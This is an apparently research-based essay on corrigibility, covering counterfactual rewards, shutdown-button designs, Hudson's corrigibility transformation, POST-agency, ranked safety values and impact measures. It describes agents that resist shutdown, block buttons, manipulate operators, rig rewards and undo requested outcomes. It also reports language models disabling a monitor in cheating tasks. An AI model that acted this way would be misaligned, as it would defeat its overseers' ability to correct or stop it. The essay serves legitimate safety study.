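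The default policy would perform badly if the robot followed it, with an average reward of −1. The robot would lose 1 for each ID check and would serve drinks at random, because the model treats a check at the bar as a coin toss. This does no harm, because the robot never follows the default and only has to predict what ID checks would have shown. The method doesn't make the robot a better judge of age, though. About a third of its drinks still go to minors, because looks mislead it as often as before.

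Armstrong and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld, a simulated board on which an agent moves from square to square. The agent could ask a parent what its career should be, then collect either money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so the counterfactual agent's reward depended on which career she would have named.

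When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking, so it stayed undecided between the careers. It took the money, which it valued at 4.9. Under the goal it had avoided learning, it earned −0.1, while the counterfactual agent went straight to the stethoscope and earned 0.9. In another version, each parent was equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer, and valued its policy at 5.2. Its true score was 2.45, compared with 5.0 for the counterfactual agent.

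The mother's answer counts as correct in these true scores. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the agent follows its default faithfully, but it assumes that the default is good.

### The same robot with a different default

Armstrong and O'Rourke consider only the ID-checking default for their robot. The following calculation is not in their paper, but it uses their model and probabilities and changes only the default.

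Suppose the default is "give everyone a wristband". An adult would certainly have one, and a minor would have one unless a human checked, which happens with probability 0.01. Even when the robot is sure that a customer is a minor, serving that customer is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so the robot serves everyone.

Two other defaults are easy to work out in the same way:

| Default policy | Chance that an adult would have a wristband | Chance that a minor would have one | Whom the robot serves |
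|---|---|---|---|
| Check every ID | 1 | 0 | People it thinks are probably adults |
| Give wristbands to people who look mature | 0.67 | 0.33 | People it thinks are probably adults |
| Give everyone a wristband | 1 | 0.99 | Everyone |
| Give nobody a wristband | 0.01 | 0 | Nobody |

The robot behaves honestly at the door in all four cases, because only the penalties matter there. With the "everyone" default, it refuses to give a teenager a wristband at the door but serves the same teenager at the bar. It also serves minors whose wristbands a human has taken away, which the original scheming robot did not do.

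Y is unriggable in every row of the table. The theorem guarantees that the robot cannot tamper with the event, even if the designers picked the wrong one. The default doesn't have to be a good policy in itself. Checking every ID takes a lot of work and sorting by looks is unreliable, but both work as defaults because adults get wristbands much more often than minors do. Refusing everyone is the closest policy here to the inaction that many impact measures use as a default, but it gives almost no information about age.

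Even a good default can fail if the robot's model of the world is wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke require designers to calculate with the agent's own model, which preserves the indifference but also brings the agent's mistakes into the reward. If the robot wrongly believed that 60% of minors carry a fake ID good enough to pass, it would value serving a known minor at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. It would then serve everyone, even with the default of checking every ID.

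*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) says that an agent can estimate such a counterfactual from experience only if the processes that determine its reward are learnable and stable, and work the same way in the real world as in the world under the default policy. It also warns that the agent may still want more information about what its reward would have been, and might interrogate people forcefully to get it.

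The policy counterfactual also gives people no real control over the agent. When a human removes a customer's wristband, the robot treats this only as evidence of the customer's age. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the method is not useful if people want the event X to steer the agent in the actual world. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* notes that such an agent may ignore a real update to its reward function if nobody would have made that update under the default policy.

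In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, the same change that stops an agent from rigging its reward also stops people from correcting it. Suppose people tell an agent to maximise the reward they will write on a piece of paper an hour from now. The agent can forge the paper. If they instead tell it to maximise the reward they would have written had they never switched it on, forging the paper gains it nothing. But if they watch the agent for an hour, learn something alarming and write down a different reward, the agent will ignore that too. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so designers who want an unriggable one must settle a great deal in advance.

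### Counting only the customers whom a human checks

With the causal counterfactual, the real wristband matters again. Rewards depend on the random 1% of customers whose ID a human checks. The robot earns 1 for serving a drink to an adult in this group, loses 1 for serving a minor in it, and gets nothing for serving anyone else. The robot usually can't tell who is in the group, since it notices a check only when it receives a penalty.

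When a human checks a customer, the customer ends up with a wristband if they are an adult and without one if they are a minor, whatever the robot did at the door. Giving out extra wristbands therefore doesn't increase the robot's drink reward. If a customer looks too young, there is a 1/3 chance that they are an adult and a 1/100 chance that a human checks them, so the robot's expected drink reward is 1/300 whether or not it gives them a wristband. It has a 2/300 chance of a penalty if it gives one and a 1/300 chance if it refuses, so it refuses.

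At the bar, the robot looks for a wristband. If a human has checked the wearer's age, the wearer is an adult, so serving that person has a small positive value. Serving someone without a wristband has a negative value. The robot therefore refuses people without wristbands and serves those with them, even when it suspects that a particular wearer is under 18. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that, in general, once X is settled either way, the agent pursues the reward that the designers attached to that outcome.

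The robot acts as if a human had confirmed every wristband, although humans check only one customer in a hundred. *The best value indifference method so far*, another Alignment Forum post, describes the danger in an earlier shutdown version. In that version, rare quantum events press the shutdown button or block it, and the agent cares only about what happens in those cases. It behaves as if no person could really press the button. It also plans for cases in which someone tries to press a blocked button and then resists when nothing happens, so it may have a reason to manipulate that person.

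The method also fails if the robot can tell whom the humans have checked. If it saw that the inspector was on a break, the drink reward for customers who arrived during the break would be zero, and the robot would have no reason to care which of them it served.

Carey and Everitt describe a closely related method called causal indifference. The agent plans for a weighted mixture of worlds with and without a shutdown instruction, but ignores any effect its own actions have on the weights. Unlike a utility-indifferent agent, it has a reason to prepare for the instruction.

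Effective disbelief makes an agent act as if some unriggable event Z could never happen. Nobody has to give the agent a false belief to achieve this. The designers can instead pay it a constant c if Z happens and its ordinary reward R if Z does not. Its expected reward is then

c × P(Z) + (1 − P(Z)) × E[R | not Z]

Because Z is unriggable, no policy changes P(Z), so the agent can improve only the last factor. An agent certain that Z would not happen would maximise the same quantity. The two agents therefore behave identically, which is Armstrong and O'Rourke's theorem.

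For the wristband robot, let Z be "no human checks this customer". The robot then keeps its original reward but acts as if a human will check everyone. Under that assumption, giving a wristband to someone who looks too young leads to a penalty with probability 2/3 and a drink sale with probability 1/3, for an expected reward of −1/3. Refusing leads to a penalty and a sale with probability 1/3 each, for an expected reward of 0, so the robot refuses.

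The theorem holds only if Z is unriggable. An honest robot earns an average of 1/6 on each customer whom a human checks. If the robot could influence whether a human checks, it would try to attract checks when c is 0, perhaps by looking careless, and to prevent them when c is 1. A fixed reward for shutting down creates the same two bad incentives.

### Changing goals between the door and the bar

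Armstrong and O'Rourke's remaining method treats the robot's two jobs as separate goals and adds a corrective reward when it moves from one to the other. Suppose R is the reward for work at the door and R′ is the reward for serving drinks. At the changeover, the robot receives

C = (best expected value under R) − (expected value under R′)

C resembles the correction term in the 2015 shutdown design, but it depends on the history the robot has actually reached. The robot expects to earn 1 at the bar for each customer with a wristband, so C subtracts 1 in advance. The robot earns it back by serving the drink. For a customer without a wristband, C subtracts nothing and the robot serves no drink. The robot therefore gains nothing from handing out extra wristbands, and it gives them only to people who look mature. After the changeover C is fixed, so the robot maximises its reward for serving drinks.

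The weakness of this scheme is that the robot has no reason to keep it. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that deleting the corrective reward would not change an agent's expected reward. To make the correction more stable, they suggest subtracting only (1 − ε) times the value of the new goal, for some small ε. In the concert model, this leaves the robot with a profit of ε on each wristband. It would still sort people honestly as long as ε was below 1/297, or about 0.0034. Above that, the profit from an extra wristband would outweigh the added risk of a penalty. *Corrigibility Transformation* also breaks an indifference with a small bonus, which it gives for accepting updates.

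Farquhar and colleagues get a similar separation without a counterfactual. They train the model on each step's own reward, plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. When the model writes the tests, that step isn't rewarded for passing them later, so the model has no incentive to make them easy. In their experiment, the model trained this way had a lower measured reward than the ordinarily trained model but wrote much better code. It could still gain by misleading the overseer within a single step, and it would not learn good strategies that the overseer didn't understand.

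Sometimes a person takes over an agent's behaviour for a while without changing its goal. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Half of its trips therefore earn nothing, which lowers the average reward for a trip to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its designers wanted it to keep preferring the trips.

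Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy rather than as part of the task. They call an agent safely interruptible if it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Whether it does so depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both estimate how much each action is worth. Q-learning updates its estimate using the best action available next, so it makes no difference if a person forces the agent to do something else. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, so interruptions affect its estimates. A small change to Sarsa fixes this by making it update, during an interruption, with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, one the agent might have taken if left alone.

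The proofs require that the agent sometimes escape interruption so it can keep exploring, although the probability of interruption may approach 1 over time. *Corrigibility Transformation* points out a more serious restriction, that the agent's model of the world must leave out the agent itself and the shutdown signals. Orseau and Armstrong also leave scheduled interruptions to later work. If people switch a robot off at 2 a.m. every night, it should finish or secure its work beforehand, but a robot that acts as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to do so.

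## Later shutdown designs, with and without counterfactuals

In the 2015 shutdown design, the agent conditions on the button not being pressed, which leads it to manage the news. Several later designs use an intervention instead, so the agent plans as though something outside its world had fixed the button's state. Others drop the counterfactual and change the agent's preferences.

### Holding the button still

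Under do(no press), the arm that the agent could build in the coin example still swings after tails, but the button doesn't move. Tails is therefore as likely in the imagined world as in the real one, so the agent gains nothing by building the arm.

| Choice | Value given no press | Value given do(no press) |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the coin | 5 | 5 |
| Build a free arm | 10 | 5 |
| Build an arm that costs 4 | 6 | 1 |
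| Leave an arm that presses on heads | 0 | 5 |
| Take a 1-in-1,000 chance of 10, with an arm that presses on failure | 10 | 0.01 |

The agent no longer has a reason to build an arm or to remove one someone else installed. It also prefers a safe job worth 9 to the long-odds gamble.

But the intervention has to cover the whole calculation. Suppose the designers apply it only to the correction term, so that after a press the agent receives what it would have expected with the button held still. If the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button and the agent receives 5; if it lands heads, the button stays unpressed and the agent receives 10. The arm is then worth 7.5 on average, which is still more than watching is worth.

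The causal indifference of Carey and Everitt avoids this, because the real probability of a press does not appear in what the agent maximises:

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)]

where U_N is the utility for normal operation and U_S the utility for shutting down. The formula adds the value of a shutdown, whereas the 2015 correction term subtracted it, and this changes how the agent treats the machines it builds. In the construction example, software without a stop feature scores 10 − 1,000 = −990, and software with one scores 9.99 + 0 = 9.99. The agent includes the feature.

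In their proof, U_S is a penalty of k for failing to shut down. If k is large enough and some obedient policy exists, the agent obeys, provided that its best policies also keep people vigilant and make shutdown harmless. The agent will give up as much as k × p units of task utility to raise the chance of a proper shutdown by p, so with k = 1,000 it would give up one unit to raise that chance by a tenth of a percentage point.

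### Intervening on what people want

A proposal on the forum LessWrong, known as the causal solution to the stop button, moves the intervention from the button to the person. Its utility function is

U = B_s + V_f

Here V is whatever goal the designers gave the AI, which may be unsafe, and B is 1 if somebody presses the button and the AI then shuts down, say within a minute. The subscript s marks an imagined world where people want to press the button, and f marks one where nobody does. The AI cannot change what people want in either world, so it has nothing to gain by reassuring or frightening them. But it has a reason to keep the button working and within reach, because it would lose B if a locked door kept people from the button in world s.

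To train such an AI, designers would need a model of the world with two linked parts, one for physics and one for people's behaviour. They would run the AI's policy twice, rewarding B when the modelled people want to stop it and V when they don't. The proposer admitted that the AI might watch people very closely to find out whether they wanted to stop it. It could also shut down, collect B, and have itself restarted.

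Nate Soares, the 2015 paper's first author, objected that real people have reasons for wanting to press a button. Suppose the AI starts building something lethal and its operators run for the button. They want to stop it because they saw what it was doing, not because an outside force gave them that wish. The AI might then conclude that its utility function refers to a different kind of wish, and lock the door to keep them from the button.

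The proposer replied that intervening to set a variable to the value it already has changes nothing, so people who already want to press the button are in the same position as people whom the designers have caused to want to. Training would also include runs in which the AI's own policy had given people good reason for alarm, and the AI would learn to let them reach the button in those runs too.

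Soares objected that people's wishes never depend on the AI's actions in training, but do in the real world. A capable system would notice the difference, and its good behaviour in training would then be weak evidence of how it would behave afterwards. The proposer doubted that a neural network would generalise in this way but admitted underestimating the problem. Soares also argued that under some versions of the training scheme, the AI would benefit from scaring people early on, because it could learn which world it was in by seeing whether anything kept them from pressing the button.

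By the end, Soares accepted the central point, that an AI which assumes its actions cannot affect people's wish to shut it down sees no benefit in deceiving them about it. But other people can exploit the assumption. The proposer gave the example of somebody offering the AI $100,000 if it can do something very unsafe without getting shut down. The AI assumes that the unsafe act won't make a shutdown any more likely, so it takes the bet and carries out the act. In Audere's sealed bet the agent lost only paperclips, but this bet leads the AI to behave dangerously.

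### Two subagents, each with a veto

A later LessWrong proposal splits the AI into two subagents that assume opposite things about the shutdown button. The working subagent maximises E[u1 | do(unpressed)], where u1 is the utility for normal work. The shutdown subagent maximises E[u2 | do(pressed)], where u2 rewards shutting down. If they don't agree on an action at a given step, the AI takes a default action the designers chose.

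The subagents can also make binding deals. Each assumes that the button will end up in its favour, so each is willing to bet all its influence on the outcome. The working subagent therefore gets full control if nobody presses the button, and the shutdown subagent gets it if somebody does. Before that, the AI can take only actions that both rate at least as highly as the default. Neither has a reason to manipulate the button, because each assumes that nothing the AI does can affect whether it is pressed.

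The veto deals with the 2015 successor example. Suppose the default is to leave the building site idle, which is worth 0 to both subagents. Software without a stop feature is worth −1,000 to the shutdown subagent, which vetoes it. Software with the feature is worth 0 to the shutdown subagent and 9.99 to the other, so neither vetoes it.

The protection depends on the default. If the default were to leave dangerous machinery running, which the shutdown subagent values at −2,000, the subagent would accept the software without a stop feature as an improvement. A completely safe default creates the opposite problem, because a shutdown subagent that gets full utility from doing nothing can veto all work at no loss to itself. The designers therefore have to give useful work slightly more utility than idleness in a function that is supposed to reward stopping.

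The proposal was meant only to get past the obstacles in the 2015 paper, and it came with a long list of what it leaves out. Such an AI would not care if its work happened to kill the operators, since both subagents treat the button's state as independent of the operators. Commenters added that the AI would lose bets about the button and that the subagents might try to disable each other. One also asked how a subagent can keep reasoning in a world that contradicts what it knows. The proposer agreed that this was strange, said the problem affects every agent that plans by causal intervention, and did not claim to have a full answer.

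### Paying the agent as though it had refused

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* uses a counterfactual about the agent's own choice. The design covers any update to the agent's goal that people send through an approved channel, and treats shutdown as one such update.

The designers begin by letting the agent refuse updates for free. Along with each action, it chooses whether to accept or refuse any update that arrives while it is acting. An agent that can refuse at no cost has no reason to spend effort on stopping people from asking. A predictor then estimates how much total reward the original goal would earn if the agent took the action and refused. The agent receives that estimate as its reward whether it actually refuses or accepts, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts:

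reward = (predicted value of the action, if the agent refuses updates) + (δ if it accepts)

The agent gets this reward as soon as it chooses an action, before the action takes effect, and gives no weight to later rewards, so it gains nothing from keeping its current goal.

In Hudson's running example, an agent on its way to a target must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. It can make a detour to a button that disables the tile. Suppose that reaching the target is worth 20 by the direct route and 16 with the detour, the tile triggers a request nine times in ten, and the bonus is 1.

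| Plan | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go direct, refuse updates | 20 | 20 |
| Go direct, accept updates | 2 | 21 |
| Disable the tile, refuse updates | 16 | 16 |
| Disable the tile, accept updates | 16 | 17 |

Going direct and accepting was the worst plan under the original goal and is now the best. The agent earns the bonus for being willing to accept a request, even if none comes, so it has no reason to provoke one. The design also passes the coin test. An agent that refused the arm's press would carry on after both heads and tails, so the arm is worth 5, the same as watching.

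Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has, and that it does not reduce the agent's performance before an update arrives. To cover successor agents, the designers also subtract a penalty for creating agents that would resist updates, and they make it large enough to outweigh any possible gain. This requires a list of the actions that create such agents. Hudson leaves a full definition to later work and suggests starting with actions that train a neural network on a goal that resists updates.

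### What happened in the gridworlds

In the first of two gridworld experiments, the agent had to cross two tiles, each of which sent a shutdown request 90% of the time. The agent was supposed to accept shutdown from one tile, the approved channel, and disable the other. Hudson trained each design 64 times. On the two boards where the approved tile was active, the transformed agent accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs, about as often as the tile sent a request, while no other design reached 10%.

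One of the alternatives was an agent that had to obey every request, which gave it a reason to prevent requests. In 63% of runs on one board and 80% on the other, it learned to press the button that disabled the approved tile.

The second experiment rewarded an agent for picking fruit, ripe or unripe. If it picked unripe fruit under supervision, it usually received an update that would make it pick only ripe fruit. An ordinary agent refused about 95% of these updates, while the transformed agent accepted between 95% and 98%. The agent that could not refuse updates learned to avoid picking unripe fruit under supervision. On the board with the most fruit, it picked 5.2 unripe pieces per episode unsupervised and 0.3 under supervision. A large reward for getting updated worked nearly as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful, but the acceptance rate fell to 74% when fruit was scarce.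 The agent offered this reward also tended to pass over ripe fruit beside it to look for a supervised piece that would trigger an update.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, using only their instructions. On coding tasks that the models could pass only by cheating, they disabled a monitor 73% of the time when their goal was to pass without being caught, and 1% of the time when they had the transformed goal. This is weaker evidence, because the transformed goal included an explicit instruction not to disable the monitor.

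### What the predictor has to get right

The reward depends on what would happen if the agent refused, but a well-trained agent almost never refuses. When nobody sends an update, refusing and accepting lead to the same result, so the predictor can learn from either. But it can learn what follows a refused request only from actual refusals. Hudson suggests making the agent sometimes refuse at random so that the predictor keeps getting examples.

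Refusal must also carry no penalty in the predicted world. Suppose that people who met with a refusal would cut the agent's power half the time. In the example above, the direct route with refusal would then be worth 20 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 11. The agent would get 12 for going direct and accepting, and 17 for disabling the tile first. It would therefore disable the tile to avoid the consequences of a refusal that it was never going to make. The same would happen if the predictor wrongly predicted that people would react this way.

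A predictor rewarded for accuracy may also steer the agent towards actions that are easy to predict. Hudson proposes making two predictors compete, so that neither gains from the choice of action. Some ways of blocking updates may not reduce the agent's utility. The transformation gives the agent no reason to avoid those, so designers should ensure that every way of disrupting the channel reduces the agent's utility at least slightly.

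### Preferences with gaps

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, treats shutdown as a problem with the agent's preferences. Two theorems, one from the 2015 paper and one by Thornley, show that under conditions that look innocuous, an agent will nearly always care about when it shuts down. Suppose an agent prefers a long run that earns $2 to one that earns $1. If it values a short run exactly as much as the $1 long run, it prefers the $2 long run to the short one and has a reason to resist shutdown. If it values the short run exactly as much as the $2 long run, it prefers the short run to the $1 long run and has a reason to seek shutdown. The more finely the agent distinguishes between long runs, which it must do to be useful, the more often it will care about when it shuts down.

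The argument assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, so if it has no preference between two options, they are exactly tied and any improvement to either one breaks the tie. People's preferences often have gaps. Somebody might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

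Thornley proposes training agents to have such a gap between any two runs of different lengths, while keeping many preferences between runs of the same length. He calls this Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). "Preference" here refers only to behaviour. The agent reliably picks the better of two equally long runs, and picks at random between runs of different lengths. With some further conditions, POST implies Neutrality+, a rule under which the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how its actions change the probability of each length.

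For example, suppose an agent can leave its shutdown button alone or pay 1 unit to block it:

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Value if early | Value if late | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Block the button | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent blocks the button. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ keeps its weights on early and late shutdown the same from one row to the other. Leaving the button alone is better by 1 whether shutdown comes early or late, so this agent leaves it alone whatever the weights are.

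This design needs no causal model of the button. Misjudging how much blocking the button would delay shutdown does no harm, because the agent's choice does not depend on the probability of each length of run. The agent still has to judge correctly what an action is worth for each length. If it thought that blocking the button would gain it something for every length of run, it would block it.

Neutrality+ also conditions on when the agent stops, which again allows some news management. Suppose the agent from the coin example gives a weight of 0.9 to long runs and 0.1 to short ones, and that heads is worth 10 to it however long it runs. If it just watches, both kinds of run average 5. If it builds the arm, every long run has heads and every short run has tails, so the arm is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The agent will therefore spend resources to make heads occur in the long runs, which it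 weights more heavily, even though it won't spend any to change how long it runs.

Hudson similarly objects that such an agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. It may prepare for the command to fail, and so do its work less well in the likely case that the command succeeds.

Gaps in an agent's preferences can also leave it open to money pumps, which are series of trades that end with it paying for something it could have had for free. The agent might fill in the gaps to protect itself. Thornley answers that it can instead make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers call that irrational, but for this purpose it only has to be possible. The proposal is meant only to keep agents from resisting shutdown, not to make them accept other changes, repair safety measures or build obedient successors.

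To train the gap, designers give an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, and prevent it from seeing or remembering which lengths it chose before. Its best strategy is then to vary the length at random. Thornley and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, found that simple gridworld agents learned to do this while also pursuing their goals well within each length. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* notes, the experiments measure performance relative to the length of the run, so an agent that cuts half its runs short can still score almost perfectly. A 2026 follow-up, *Towards shutdownable agents: generalizing stochastic choice*, reports that agents trained this way were also significantly less likely to give something up to influence when they were shut down, in environments unlike those they had trained in.

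### Obedience ahead of the task

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that no single reward can meet all the 2015 requirements, so it ranks the agent's goals instead. The proof concerns problems with a shutdown action that yields 0 forever, a rewiring action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any real one, and catastrophic states that the reward function mistakenly scores above zero. An agent that maximises its reward avoids shutdown whenever continuing has positive value, rewires itself as soon as it can, and will pass through a catastrophe if a large enough reward follows. The result depends largely on the rewiring action, which is defined so that it beats every honest option.

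Nayebi's agent has five rewards, here from highest to lowest priority:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Keeping the off switch usable.
3. Telling the truth.
4. Avoiding irreversible effects.
5. The task itself.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of them, with weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on the others. If the task reward lies between −1 and 1 and the smallest possible impact penalty is 0.1, then weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy the conditions of the theorem. The impossibility result does not apply here, even though a weighted sum is a single number, because the positive theorem concerns a different game, with bounded rewards and no rewiring action.

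In return, the designers give up most of the agent's independence, since the best policy asks for permission before every action. Obedience also doesn't guarantee good results. Nayebi gives the example of an overseer who approves everything, including actions worth −2 each time.

The guarantee weakens over many steps. Each safety margin must exceed everything the agent could gain later from a violation now. Raising the weight on deference can achieve this only if the agent discounts the future by more than half at each step. At a discount factor of 0.95, which Hudson's gridworld agents used, raising that weight by 1 adds 2 to the margin but 38 to the possible later gain. Nayebi suggests capping the rewards. The bound on the probability of failure also grows quickly with time. At a discount factor of 0.4, ten steps multiply the agent's errors by more than 6,000, so the bound is useful only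 if those errors are tiny.

The theorem also relies on the agent's own forecasts, because it guarantees only that the agent leaves the *predicted* chance of a successful shutdown unchanged. An agent whose model is wrong about which actions damage the switch could break it and still score perfectly on the reward for preserving it. The design also still uses a counterfactual, since its penalty for irreversible effects compares the result of each action with the result of doing nothing. Successors obey because the designers make every copy inherit the same five rewards. Nayebi proves that if an attacker rewrites a copy, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever misbehave.

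Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, reach a similar ordering in a different way. They study a robot that learns what a person wants from that person's choices, and derive a version of Thornley's result. If shutting down has a fixed value that is added to the value of the task, the robot cannot be both useful and willing to stop. The value of shutting down has to depend on what the person has just said, so that shutdown is good after "shut down" and bad after "carry on". If the robot must never evade the instruction, however valuable the task, obedience has to be worth infinitely more than the task. Ordinary utilities rule this out, because enough small gains always add up to more than any large one. Nayebi can use finite weights only because the task reward has an upper limit.

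Benavoli and colleagues also argue for incomplete preferences, but they are concerned with gaps in what people want. Developers often train language models on choices between two answers without letting the person say that the answers cannot be compared. A person forced to choose may choose differently the next time, and will look irrational to the robot. A robot that is sure of what a person wants, and believes the person chooses badly, has less reason to let them overrule it. The robot should therefore represent its own uncertainty about people's preferences and allow for gaps in them.

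If an agent gives obedience infinite priority, instead of Carey and Everitt's finite weight k, there is no limit to what it will give up to obey. If it applies that priority to probabilities, it will sacrifice its whole task for the slightest increase in the chance that it will obey.

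## Impact measures: comparing the world with one where the AI did nothing

An impact measure penalises the agent for departing from a baseline, which is the state or course of events that the designers chose for comparison. The agent then has a reason to do its task and change little else. This limits the trouble the agent causes, whereas a shutdown button helps only if somebody notices the trouble in time to press it.

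Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from three ordinary goals: making paperclips, filtering spam and curing a person's cancer. A weak AI would pursue them roughly as people intend. A very powerful one could turn the Earth's resources into paperclips, stop all spam by shutting down the internet, or get rid of the cancer by destroying every cell in the person's body. Designers could write exceptions into each goal, but the list of exceptions would have to grow with the AI's power. A limit on impact would replace the list with a single rule. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call limiting impact the "do nothing else" part of the problem, and add that it is hard to formalise.

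Armstrong and Levinstein write the AI's utility as

U = u − μR

where u is the utility of the task, R is the penalty for impact, and μ sets how much the penalty matters. They put an upper limit on u, so that the AI can't accept a large penalty in exchange for an enormous gain on the task.

The difficulty is in R, because every action changes something. Suppose an election is very close, and the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter who ends up choosing Alice over Bob, partly because there were apricots instead of biscuits. The breakfast decides the election, but nobody could have predicted that, and Armstrong and Levinstein do not want it to count as high impact. They therefore compare probabilities instead of outcomes:

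R = max |P(V | AI on) − P(V | AI off)|

V is a list of values for millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The maximum runs over all possible lists. The breakfast leaves these probabilities roughly unchanged, while an AI that took over the world would change many of them.

Even with a good R, choosing μ by trial and error is risky. Designers could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI begins to act. But a million reductions might have no effect, and the next might make the AI dangerous without it ever having been useful.

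### Counting lost options

Krakovna and colleagues split an impact measure into the baseline and a measure of deviation, which is how far the current state is from the baseline. At each step the agent receives

task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

where β does the same job as μ. With a suitable β, an agent crossing a room will walk around a vase, because breaking it would save only a little time. An agent told to make an omelette will still break the eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

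One simple deviation measure is unreachability, which depends on how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. It has an obvious flaw. After any irreversible change the penalty is at its maximum of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more for free. Relative reachability avoids this by counting all the states that the agent can no longer reach:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

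Here s is the current state, b is the baseline state, and the sum runs over every state x in the set S of possible states. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It is 1 if the agent is already at x and 0 if the agent can never reach x. If the designers discount for time, it shrinks as the number of steps needed to reach x grows.

Suppose a room contains three vases, each intact or broken, and nothing else matters. There are eight possible states, and an agent that starts with three intact vases can reach all of them. If it breaks one vase, it can reach only the four states in which that vase is broken.

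| Vases broken | States lost | Unreachability penalty | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6 of 8 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 1 | 0.875 |

The penalty now grows with the damage, although each further vase adds less than the one before.

The exact calculation requires the reachability of every state from every other, which is feasible only in very small worlds. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a representative sample of states instead. Attainable utility, a related measure, is based on how well the agent could pursue various goals rather than which states it could reach.

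### Three baselines

The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure of deviation. There are three common ones:

- The **starting state** is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The **inaction baseline** is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
- The **stepwise inaction baseline** is the world as it would be now if the agent had done everything it did up to the last step, and then nothing at that step.

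The table shows how each one handles four situations. Three come from Krakovna's work. The fourth, the cure, is an added example that works the same way as the vase on the belt.

| Situation | Starting state | Agent never acted | Agent did nothing at this step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks | The vase is intact. The agent leaves it off the belt | The vase is broken. After collecting the reward, the agent has a reason to put it back on the belt | The vase is already off the belt. The agent leaves it there |
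| The agent earns a reward for curing a patient who would have died | The patient is alive. The agent lets the cure stand | The patient is dead. After collecting the reward, the agent has a reason to undo the cure | The patient is already cured. The agent lets the cure stand |
| The agent drops a vase from a tall building, and it breaks some time later | The vase is intact, so the agent pays when it breaks | The vase is intact, so the agent pays when it breaks | A falling vase breaks by default, so the agent pays nothing when it breaks |
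| The agent is driving on a winding road and spills coffee in the car | The coffee is in the cup, so the agent pays for the spill | The coffee is in the cup, so the agent pays for the spill | The car has crashed, so the spill costs nothing |

The most alarming entries are in the middle column, where the agent returns to the baseline by undoing exactly what its designers asked for. Undoing an effect of one's own actions in this way is called offsetting.

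The starting state does well as a baseline in all four rows, but only because nobody else in them is doing anything the agent might have reason to stop. In a world with other people, it leads to interference, where the agent prevents changes it did not cause.

Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated both faults in 2018 with simple learning agents in gridworlds. In one, a conveyor belt carried a plate of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent could reach its goal in the same number of steps with or without knocking the sushi off the belt. On a scale where 0 means interference and 1 means the desired behaviour, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. A relative reachability penalty with the starting state as baseline lowered the score to 0, because the agent reliably knocked the sushi off the belt. With either of the other baselines, the score was close to 1.

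In another gridworld, the agent earned 50 points for taking a vase off a belt. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98. An agent penalized using the inaction baseline and time-discounted relative reachability scored 0, because it took the vase off, collected the points and then put the vase back on the belt to be broken. None of the penalties that used the stepwise baseline led to this kind of offsetting. The inaction baseline also avoided it when the penalty ignored travel time and counted only lost options. Taking the vase off the belt was reversible, so it incurred no penalty and left nothing to offset.

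These experiments show that the bad incentives are real, but they make the good results look easier to get than they are. The researchers gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. They also tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on the designers' true preferences. A designer who needs an impact measure does not have those preferences in a usable form.

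In a test with an off switch, agents using the inaction baseline disabled the switch when the penalty counted only lost options, but not when it counted every difference. An agent that keeps itself running gains options, and a penalty for losses doesn't discourage that.

### Delayed effects and the red light

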